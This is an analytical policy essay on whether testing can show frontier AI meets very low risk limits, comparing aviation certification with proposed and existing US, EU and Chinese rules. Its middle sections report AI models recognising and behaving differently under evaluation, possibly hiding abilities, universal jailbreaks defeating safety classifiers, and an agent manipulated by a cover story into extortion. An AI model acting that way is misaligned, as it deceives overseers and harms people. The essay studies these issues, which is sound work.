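The benefit argument is weaker when there are options besides AI now and no AI, as there usually are. A society willing to accept a 14 percent risk should still wait a year if waiting would cut the risk to 7 percent and the only loss were a year of higher incomes. The ALARP principle similarly requires reducing even a tolerable risk where that is reasonably practicable. A regulator could also approve AI for medical research while holding back a more dangerous general model. Anyone who counts the future generations that extinction would prevent should accept a long delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

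### Risk without consent

In the one-step model, the same person receives the extra income and takes the risk. In reality, a developer's shareholders may gain far more than a farmer who has never used AI, but a large enough catastrophe would kill them both. Nobody can opt out of the risk of extinction the way a patient can refuse a risky drug. Franzen reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused that company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

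For the same reason, HSE sets a stricter limit for the public than for workers. Even the AI companies' executives may not have chosen the risk freely. Russell told Fortune (2026) that he believes the heads of the main AI companies want to stop the race, but that if one stopped alone, competitors would overtake the company and its investors would remove its head.

Requiring everyone's consent would be impossible, however. Legislatures decide for people who live near power stations or under flight paths without asking each of them, and they also decide for people who would benefit from a technology but have no say in whether a regulator delays it. The lack of consent is therefore a strong reason not to let developers set the limit, but it doesn't show how low the limit should be. A legislature could accept more risk than Russell would in return for cheaper medicine and higher incomes, though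 it would also be accepting that risk for people in other countries, who can't vote it out.

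## Whether testing can show that an AI model meets a very low risk limit

If a legislature set a risk limit for frontier AI, somebody would have to show that a model met it. Running the model many times and counting the failures can't show this for very low limits, because it would take far more testing than anyone can do. Engineers working on aircraft software established this more than thirty years ago.

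### Three billion hours without a failure

If a product goes through n trials without failing, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The same rule applies to side effects in a drug trial. If failures occur at a steady rate, it also applies when n is the number of hours of operation without a failure.

| Limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
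|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The bottom row shows aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure. If even one failure occurs during testing, the developer has to fix the fault, and the fix may introduce a new one, so the earlier hours without failure are much weaker evidence about the changed product.

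In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli looked for a way around these numbers for software that flies an aircraft and found none. One method they considered was to measure how a program improves as programmers remove its bugs, then project the trend. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent with one bug removed to 0.08 percent with six removed. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough once 23 bugs had been removed, but waiting for the last bug alone to appear would take about 340,000 years.

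Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If the versions failed independently, modest tests of each would be enough to show a very low risk of failure, because the probabilities multiply. But when the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

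A short test can miss this problem. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who concluded from this that the versions fail independently would estimate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe. Someone who has no prior opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it even odds of running for another 1,000 without failing. An observer who finishes that test expecting a million failure-free hours must essentially have expected them at the start.

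Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that act rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could show the same level of reliability that would take over a million years to show for a system that receives ten inputs a second.

### Billions of prompts

A chatbot may be closer to that exception than to a flight computer, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once. If each test prompt costs one cent, three billion would cost $30 million, which a large AI company could afford.

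But that would only bound the failure rate per prompt. If users send a billion prompts a day, a failure rate of one in a billion means a failure every day. To show that a model would fail less than once a year, the developer would need about 1.1 trillion test prompts without a failure, which would cost $11 billion.

Someone also has to check the answers. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier paper and noted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so the main doubt was now whether the test set-up and the method of judging results were trustworthy. For AI, another model usually has to do the judging, because people can't read a trillion answers. If that model doesn't recognise a certain kind of dangerous answer, running more tests won't reveal it.

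They also objected when people cited their work as showing that no one can demonstrate a risk below a fixed level, such as 1 in 10,000. The lowest risk that can be demonstrated depends on the system and the evidence. A reactor's emergency shutdown program may have only a few lines of code, so engineers can establish much more about it than about an air traffic control network.

### Assurance by process

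Aviation regulators avoided the problem by accepting evidence of a disciplined software development process instead of a measured failure rate. The FAA's system safety guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, acknowledges that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible because nobody can list all the states it could be in.

The process comes from an industry standard called DO-178. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes DO-178B, the version then in use. DO-178B assigns software to one of five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. A manufacturer must meet 66 objectives for level A, 65 for B, 57 for C and 28 for D. Some objectives require checks by people independent of the developers, and the manufacturer must be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests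 that check it. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* recognises the current version, DO-178C, which also consists of objectives, activities and descriptions of evidence.

To meet one level A objective, for example, engineers write tests from the requirements alone, then measure whether those tests exercise every branch of the code, including each condition that can change a decision. If some code never runs, either the requirements are incomplete or the code does something nobody asked for. This can reveal hidden behaviour without anyone estimating how often it would occur.

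But it is unclear why meeting more objectives should produce a particular failure rate. Between level B and level A, the permitted rate falls a hundredfold, and the list grows by one objective (though more of the checks must be independent). Rushby suggests thinking of the objectives as evidence that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure. The chance of failure is then at most

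chance that the software is imperfect × chance that it fails if imperfect.

Nuclear regulators assume that software is imperfect and test how likely it is to fail, typically down to 1 in 1,000 for each time a reactor's safety system has to act. Aviation regulators assume that imperfect software will fail, so they rely entirely on a low chance that the software is imperfect. Rushby doubts that the aviation process gets that chance down to one in a billion. Judging by incidents in flight, he thinks recent software may fail about once in 10 million hours, or more often.

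The safety record is very good all the same. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, noted that nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to a software failure, but also that there were no public experimental data on whether the standard was the reason. If engineers don't know which parts of the process matter, they could drop one that does. Even the flight record can't confirm that the software meets the official limit. Rushby, in *Explaining Certification*, used a figure of 100 million flight hours for the Airbus A320 family without a catastrophic software failure. By the 3/n rule, that supports an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 in 100 million per hour, which is 30 times the official limit.

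Rushby also found that essentially all failures of flight software came from wrong requirements and none from programming errors. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes fit this pattern, because MCAS did what its designers had specified. Checking code against requirements offers little protection when the requirements themselves are dangerous.

Assurance by process therefore depends on knowing what the software should do, tracing those requirements to the code, and having long experience with similar products. It suits airliners well because they resemble one another and their designs change only every 10 or 20 years.

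### Why frontier AI does not fit that process

A frontier model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, rather than from rules that engineers write. DO-178 would have engineers trace a requirement such as "do not help anyone make a weapon" to particular numbers, which none can do. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) faces a milder version of this problem with AI in aircraft. In a paper for a regulators' conference, EASA (2026) acknowledged that the behaviour of learned systems may be hard to describe fully through requirements. It asks applicants for evidence about the training data and how the system learned from them. It also asks them to declare an operating domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to work, and to show that it performs safely there.

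A general-purpose model has no such domain. The same model may write a school essay, operate a company's computers and advise a chemist, and users keep finding new things to do with it. Littlewood and Strigini warned that test results predict reliability only if the tests resemble real use, and that the same program can be far more reliable for one user than for another. Evaluators may also underestimate what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues point out that tests may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its users will.

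The 3/n rule also assumes that failures occur by chance, whereas attackers look for them. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested filters that Anthropic had built to stop its model from giving information about weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attacks on a prototype, some 183 people found no universal jailbreak (a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question). If attacks were random trials, the rule would imply a success rate below about one per 1,000 hours. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack an updated version. Within about a week, after roughly 3,700 hours of attempts, four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

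The comparison is imperfect because the two versions differed. But an attacker needs to find such a method only once and can then share it, after which the model's chance of failure per attempt may jump from almost zero to almost one. The attacker may not need a clever method. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who, in early 2025, gave an AI coding agent a cover story and used the agent to extort 17 organisations in a month.

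Models can also often tell that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of tests and real conversations. Given one of each, the best model could pick out the test about 83 percent of the time. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use, and adding more tests of the same kind doesn't fix this.

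A developer's past record doesn't offer much reassurance either. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has succeeded in all of n projects, someone with no other information should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten harmless models, there would still be a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh is harmful. The formula also applies only if the next model is like the earlier ones, but developers usually release a frontier model because it can do more.

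### Tests of dangerous abilities, and trials with novices

Researchers' most common proposal for getting more out of limited testing is to test whether a model has a dangerous ability at all. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered an average of 22 percent of questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model answered 44 percent correctly and outscored 94 percent of the experts.

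On a test with 322 questions, the statistical uncertainty is only about five percentage points either way. Tests of longer tasks are much less precise because each attempt is expensive, which limits how many can be run. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, six successes in ten tries are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 26 to 88 percent. If a model had failed all ten times, its true success rate could still have been as high as 26 percent.

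The bigger uncertainty is how test scores relate to risk. A model that outscores virologists on written questions might still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

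The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by enough to exclude chance. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made novices somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than doubled their chance of success. Anterola and colleagues would set a future limit for biological weapons at roughly a doubling, so even a careful trial could not show whether the models were above or below that limit.

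A larger trial would help. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as in this trial, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent. Developers would probably release better models before researchers could recruit that many people and publish the results. The participants in this trial used models from mid-2025, and much more capable ones are available now.

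### Predicting rare failures from common ones

Another approach is to use near failures that appear in a test to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere estimated the probability that a model would give a dangerous answer to each of many harmful questions, even when that answer was far too unlikely to turn up in ordinary testing. The highest probabilities tend to follow a regular statistical pattern, which the researchers extended to predict how likely a dangerous answer would be to the worst question in a much larger set.

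Their forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. In one set of predictions, from 900 questions to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. That is impressive for such a long extrapolation. A developer could use such forecasts to predict that a model that looked safe in a small trial will fail after its public release.

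These forecasts still can't confirm that a model meets a very low risk limit. About one in seven was wrong by more than a factor of ten, and the researchers could check them only because they could test the larger set of questions. Butler and Finelli had made this objection about software, arguing that an experiment can disprove a statistical model where failures are common enough to count, but can't confirm it where they are too rare. The forecasts also depend on new questions coming from the same source as the old ones, which is no longer true when an attacker invents a new type of jailbreak.

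### Risk models built on expert judgement

Several groups are trying to build risk models for AI like those nuclear engineers use for meltdowns, but Ziosi and colleagues describe this work as "nascent" compared with similar work in other industries. Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that influence it. In a simplified version for phishing, the quality of a fraudulent message might depend on the model's ability and the attacker's skill, and the victim's response might depend on the quality of the message. When a new test result arrives, an analyst updates one part of the network and recalculates the rest. The network makes the assumptions visible, but experts still have to estimate many of the probabilities.

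For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records for such probabilities. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent under the assumption that AI models could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. With better safeguards on models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, it fell to 0.4 percent.

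These judgements are useful for identifying which measures might matter, but the historical record is too short to check the figures. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a rate of 0.3 percent a year would take 1,000 years without such an epidemic. One forecast in the study could be checked, and it appears to have been wrong. Most participants did not expect AI models to match the virologists before 2030, but tests suggested that o3 had already done so by April 2025.

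Multiplying several uncertain estimates also makes the result more uncertain. Suppose a risk model multiplies five estimates, each of which could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the result could be wrong by a factor of about 12 either way. If the same mistake affects all five, it could be wrong by a factor of 243. An analyst could use such a model to argue that a risk of 1 in 10 is too high, but not to distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in 10 million.

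### Safety cases

A safety case brings this evidence together in one argument. Rushby compares this with following a standard such as DO-178, which contains years of shared experience but changes slowly. A safety case makes its reasoning explicit and can fit an unusual product, so it is attractive for frontier AI, which has no equivalent of DO-178. But Rushby also cites concern about how far to trust safety cases for new systems. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that the aircraft's safety case was worthless.

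In 2025 Anthropic published the *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which is close to a safety case for Claude Opus 4, a model already in use. The report assessed whether the model might, on its own initiative, act in ways that made a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic argued that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals, and that its limited abilities and the company's monitoring would restrict what it could do. The report concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, though not with every part of the argument.

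An outside review makes the conclusion more credible. But "very low" has no stated numerical range. One reader might take it to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million, so nobody can compare it with a numerical limit.

Even a safety case with a number has to allow for the chance that its argument is wrong. Suppose it concludes that the risk is 1 in a million, and a reviewer is 99 percent sure that the reasoning is sound. If the risk would be 1 in 1,000 should the reasoning turn out to be wrong, the reviewer should put the total at

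0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1 in 91,000.

That is 11 times the stated risk, and nearly all comes from the reviewer's 1 percent doubt. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that if they rewrote their original paper, the main change would probably be more weight on this kind of doubt.

### What a developer can show today

The strongest claim a developer can support is that a model lacks a particular dangerous ability. If skilled testers give a model good tools and plenty of attempts and it can't manage even the easier steps of a cyberattack, it is unlikely to carry out the whole attack. The claim is weaker when the model almost succeeds or might be hiding what it can do, and it can stop being true when someone builds better tools for the model. Developers are also becoming less able to make this claim. After Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack, no developer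 of a similarly capable model could rely on it for cyberattacks.

A developer can also show that a safeguard withstood a stated effort, such as 3,000 hours of attacks by 183 people. This is moderately strong evidence that the safeguard would withstand attackers with similar skills and time, but much weaker evidence that it would withstand a government with a larger budget, or the public once someone shares a successful method. The evidence is more useful if the developer keeps looking for new attacks after release and can repair the safeguard quickly.

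The claim that the overall probability of catastrophe is below a very low limit is the hardest to support. Current methods might support a claim that the risk is below 1 in 100 for some models and some kinds of harm, though largely on expert judgement. They can't support a claim that it is below 1 in a million, let alone below the stricter limits that some people have proposed for extinction. Tests can more easily show that a model exceeds a limit than that it meets one. If the limit is one dangerous answer in a million prompts, a single such answer in 1,000 representative prompts is strong evidence that the model exceeds it.

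A regulator could therefore use tests to reject some dangerous models without being able to certify that the rest are safe. It is also hard to establish how many dangerous models the tests would pass. In the earlier illustration with a possible loss of one million, a test was worth relying on only if it passed fewer than 1 in 1,300 dangerous products. To demonstrate that under the 3/n rule, a regulator would have to run the test on about 3,900 models known to be dangerous and find that it caught every one.

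## Proposed and existing approval rules for frontier AI

Tests often don't show whether a frontier model is dangerous, so a law has to specify who must produce better evidence and what happens to the model in the meantime. *Certified Safe* recounts that Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that OpenAI supported licensing, and that Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told senators that "we need a licensing regime". Congress has not created one. In 2026 Anthropic and a group of House members each proposed a weaker system, in which companies could release models without permission but the government could stop dangerous ones.

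### A full approval regime on paper

Salvador's *Certified Safe* comes closest to copying how the FAA approves a new airliner. It describes a Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy. A company would need the agency's approval at several points between first design and public release.

A company starts by telling the agency how much computation it plans to use for training. Projects below 10²⁶ operations normally need nothing more, which keeps the agency's workload small, though it can call in a smaller model with an unusual design. Above that threshold, the company may not begin training until a board of agency officials and independent experts has authorised it. The application has to include:

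- the model's design, its training data and the planned form of release;
- a timetable showing how much computation each stage of training will use;
- forecasts of what the model will be able to do at set points during training;
- safety measures for the training itself;
- evidence that the data centres are secure enough for a model of that ability.

Approval comes this early because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. Someone could steal it, or the company could secretly use it internally.

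The forecasts help the agency notice surprises. If a company forecasts that its half-trained model will complete 20 to 30 percent of a set of hacking tasks and the model completes 50 percent, the company has to revise its later forecasts and may have to tighten security. If a model is already among the best in the world a third of the way through training, the board can order a pause. Companies would have a reason to forecast accurately, since forecasting too high would require expensive security and forecasting too low would risk a pause. But the plan allows wide ranges for unusual models, so a company could forecast 10 to 70 percent and rarely be wrong.

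While the model trains, the agency and the company agree on the requirements for release and how to test whether the model meets them. In aviation, these requirements can be exact. A twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent once it is 400 feet up after take-off, and its emergency lights must last at least ten minutes. The Airbus A380 also had to meet 32 special conditions.

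Nobody has written a comparable list for AI. Salvador does not attempt one, saying that a sufficient list would probably be longer than the whole proposal. Under the plan, requirements would be specific and together cover every important danger, but these aims conflict. A maximum rate of biased answers on a published test is easy to check, yet a model could meet a hundred such requirements and still have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to list. Salvador therefore suggests that the agency might begin with broad principles. Companies would then know less about what evidence the agency will accept, and the process would be less predictable than it is in aviation.

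After training, the company runs the agreed tests and uses the results to argue that the model meets each requirement. The agency has full access to the model, including its internal workings. It repeats a sample of the experiments without telling the company in advance which ones, and it can add tests of its own that the company has never seen. If the model fails a requirement, the company can change the model or ask to release it more narrowly, for example only to vetted laboratories. Changing the model means repeating many of the tests, so most companies would probably rather narrow the release.

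A model that meets every requirement gets a deployment card, which lists the conditions under which the company may release it. Any other use is illegal. The company must also retest the model as people build better tools for it, report incidents, and admit inspectors. The agency can suspend or revoke the approval.

The card would certify that the model met the listed requirements, which is a weaker claim than that its risk is below some limit. The schedule also looks dated, because Salvador assumed in 2024 that developers release a new generation every one or two years, and leading companies now release models far more often. The plan does allow small updates to stay on sale while the company repeats a sample of the tests, but this depends on the agency being able to tell a small update from a large one.

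### How closely Anthropic's plan resembles aviation

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation modelled on agencies like the FAA in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Until then he had mostly supported transparency laws, because he thought rules written before the risks were clear would miss the most important ones. He wrote that Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit software flaws had removed doubt about the risks. He argued that frontier models should now have to undergo technical testing, and that their release should be "blocked or reversed" by the government if they fell short of high safety standards.

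The *Advanced AI Framework*, a plan that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish the results when they released a significantly more capable model, and would publish a wider risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report and the developer's most capable models would then publish a review of the report.

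An airliner stays on the ground until the FAA certifies its design. Anthropic's plan has no equivalent step. A developer could release a model as soon as it had published its own results, and a government agency could act only after finding one of four violations:

- the company had not published the required documents or obtained the required evaluation;
- the evaluator was not independent or not qualified;
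- the evaluator did not get enough time or access;
- the company's risk assessment or the evaluator's review found that a model, as released, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

The evaluator reviews the six-monthly report, so a model released just after one report could be on the market for nearly six months before an outside review had to cover it.

Anthropic offers governments several options for enforcement. In the strictest, the agency can fine the company, forbid it to release more models until it has corrected the violation, or limit the use of models already on sale. In a milder version, the agency has to ask a court to do these things. Another option would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, so its experts could not block a model that the company and its evaluator had both concluded was safe. By contrast, the FAA makes its own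 finding that an aircraft complies, even though manufacturers do most of the work behind that finding.

Inconclusive evidence would keep a model off the market under Salvador's plan, *Certified Safe*, but leave it on sale under Anthropic's. Suppose the law set the limit at a doubling of novices' success in the laboratory, and the only evidence was the inconclusive 2026 trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues. The company couldn't use the trial to show that its model stayed below the limit, as *Certified Safe* would require, and the agency couldn't use it to show that the model exceeded the limit, as Anthropic's plan would require.

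Salvador argues that this difference is smaller than it looks. Since no company wants to launch a product that the regulator will withdraw a week later, the argument goes, the power to order a recall is effectively the power to approve releases. This is persuasive when the regulator is quick and confident, but less so when the evidence is unclear, as when the FAA left the 737 MAX flying after its first crash. A recall also can't retrieve a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

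Amodei compared AI to "cars, airplanes, or drugs", and Anthropic's plan is closest to the American system for cars, which combines self-certification with recalls. The plan adds a compulsory outside examiner, which is an improvement on self-certification. But a model would not need a certificate before release under these options, although the label "FAA-style" suggests it would. Anthropic describes the options as a range, and says governments could start with a lighter version and tighten it as models improve and evaluators gain experience.

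When evaluators are private, a company can look for a lenient one. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and, at least in important cases, assign the best ones to companies at random. It also suggests that a common fund pay the evaluators.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) is a U.S. House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places more duties on larger developers. The heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

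A large developer would have to register before building or running a frontier model, providing only names, addresses, owners and contacts. It would also have to publish a report on each new model before or at release, but neither the registration nor the report would need anyone's approval.

The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess their safety work at least every six months. The organisation would judge whether the developer had reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

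This applies the FDA's kind of test to catastrophes, and it could permit a lot of risk. A model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits that might also cause a $1 trillion disaster would pass as long as the chance of the disaster was below 5 percent. If a $10 million safeguard could halve that chance, the ALARP principle would require the company to add it, but the bill's definition would not, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. The department could demand more through its minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks.

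The verifiers would face little legal pressure to be strict. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The main sanction is the loss of its licence. The department must revoke the licence if models the verifier passed turn out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had already reported the problem. Because catastrophes are rare, a lenient verifier could operate for a long time before one exposed its mistakes.

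The standard for stopping a model is different. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which is defined with the same casualty and damage figures as in California's SB 53. A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

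The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the evidence, without warning the company first if the danger left no time to do so. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need a full written finding and would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. The Secretary would have to make eight such findings to keep a model off the market for two years.

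Release is therefore the default before an order is issued and whenever one expires, but the government has the advantage while an order is in force. With narrow exceptions, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it. They could overturn a final order only on limited grounds, such as arbitrariness, and a lawsuit would not automatically suspend it.

The reach of the bill's emergency power depends on how judges interpret "imminent." The bill defines an imminent risk as a "present or impending" one. A risk can be present long before any harm occurs, so the government could argue that any model that makes a deadly attack foreseeably more likely already poses an imminent risk. A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless. The government's reading would turn the emergency power into a fairly general power to block dangerous models, while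 the developer's might limit it to cases where an attack or escape was close at hand.

| | FAA, for airliners | *Certified Safe* | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Makers of new designs | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Large developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger ones |
| Who tests | The manufacturer, under FAA oversight | The developer; the agency repeats a sample | The developer, then an independent evaluator | The developer; a licensed verifier assesses the largest |
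| Stage covered | Design to retirement | Before training until after release | Mainly release and use | Development, internal use and release |
| Standard of risk | Detailed rules, with numerical limits for system failures | Requirements agreed for each model | "Significant risk" of catastrophe | Benefits outweigh risk (assessments); imminent risk (orders) |
| Burden of proof | Manufacturer | Developer | Agency, once the developer has published its evidence | Secretary of Commerce |
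| Default outcome | Stays on the ground | No training and no release | Release | Release |
| Power to block | Refuse a certificate; ground the fleet | Refuse, pause, suspend or revoke | Fines, bans on further releases and limits on use, by agency or court | Orders lasting 45 days, then 90 at a time |
| If the company disagrees | Federal court | More evidence, or a changed model or use | Fast-track court review | Hearing, then federal court |

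### What has happened in Congress

In early June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July that they had drawn the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill, from that broader package, the Great American AI Act.

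The new bill would still override some state law. It would bar states from adding their own duties on transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and Rep. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Anthropic says Congress should override such laws only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own framework. If the bill passed as written, one set of federal disclosure duties would replace three sets of state duties, and the federal government would gain an emergency power that none of those states has.

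In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, asked for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and for new language on keeping models contained. He was responding to an incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). None of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor by then (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

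A Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, goes further towards approval. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, where Salvador also placed the imaginary agency. Developers above a computation threshold would have to submit their models for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. But a testing law becomes an approval regime only if models that do badly have to stay off the market.

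Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal AI legislation had largely stalled by 30 November 2026. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and their Senate leader's spokesperson has called AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that President Trump would veto whatever they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought that some Republicans might now cooperate on safety. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so supporters would need many Republican votes.

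No federal statute requires a developer to let the government test a model before release. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give a federal institute early access to their models, and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, continues this work. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Obernolte that would establish the centre in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Permanent status would give the centre steadier funding and staff, but it still could not require access to a model or block its release unless Congress also gave it those powers.

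### Laws already in force or about to be

| Law | Who is covered | Before release | If the regulator does nothing | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The developer assesses and reduces risks and notifies the European Commission | Release | The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn |
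| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Public services able to influence opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and registration | The service stays blocked | Regulators can withhold registration |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for large ones | The developer publishes a report on the model | Release | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The developer publishes a safety framework | Release | None |
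| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The developer publishes its safety practices; yearly outside audits start in 2028 | Release | None |

The European Union's law puts more of the burden on the developer than the American state laws do. A developer has to assess and reduce the risks of its model, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test models itself and fine companies. It can also order a model off the European market, though the developer can challenge the order in the EU's courts. But a developer does not need the Commission's consent to release a model, and the Commission has to find a problem before it can act.

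Only China's rules prohibit release by default until it is approved. A company must complete a security assessment and register a chatbot before offering it to the Chinese public. The assessment mostly covers content, including political content that the state forbids. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company is to test the chatbot on at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from a test bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.

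That standard is easy to apply because it tolerates so many failures. A thousand questions are enough to distinguish a model that fails one time in ten from one that fails one time in five, but they would almost certainly not reveal that a model helps with a biological weapon once in a million requests. The Chinese rules show that a government can make AI companies wait for permission without stopping the industry, but not that it can test for rare catastrophes. The rules also don't cover models that a company trains but uses only internally.

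The three state laws are mainly about transparency, and Amodei says Anthropic supported all of them. Illinois goes furthest because its auditors will check each year whether a company is following its own safety practices, though a company could meet that requirement even if its practices were weak.

### The suspension of two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to suspend access to two of Anthropic's models, without relying on any of these laws.

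Congress wrote export-control law to keep sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge away from foreign countries and people who might use them against the United States. The law has no published standard for how much danger a model may pose to the public, so a developer can't tell in advance which tests its model must pass or what changes would get a suspension lifted. The government can act quickly under such a law, which is valuable in an emergency. But it could also treat two equally dangerous models differently, and outsiders would have no standard to prove it with.

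Even a vague statute would improve on this. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to describe the danger in writing, state the conditions for lifting the order and send Congress a copy within three days. Rep. Trahan's office describes the emergency procedure as the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That wording might not prevent another suspension like the one in June, since officials could say they were acting to control exports rather than to prevent a catastrophe.

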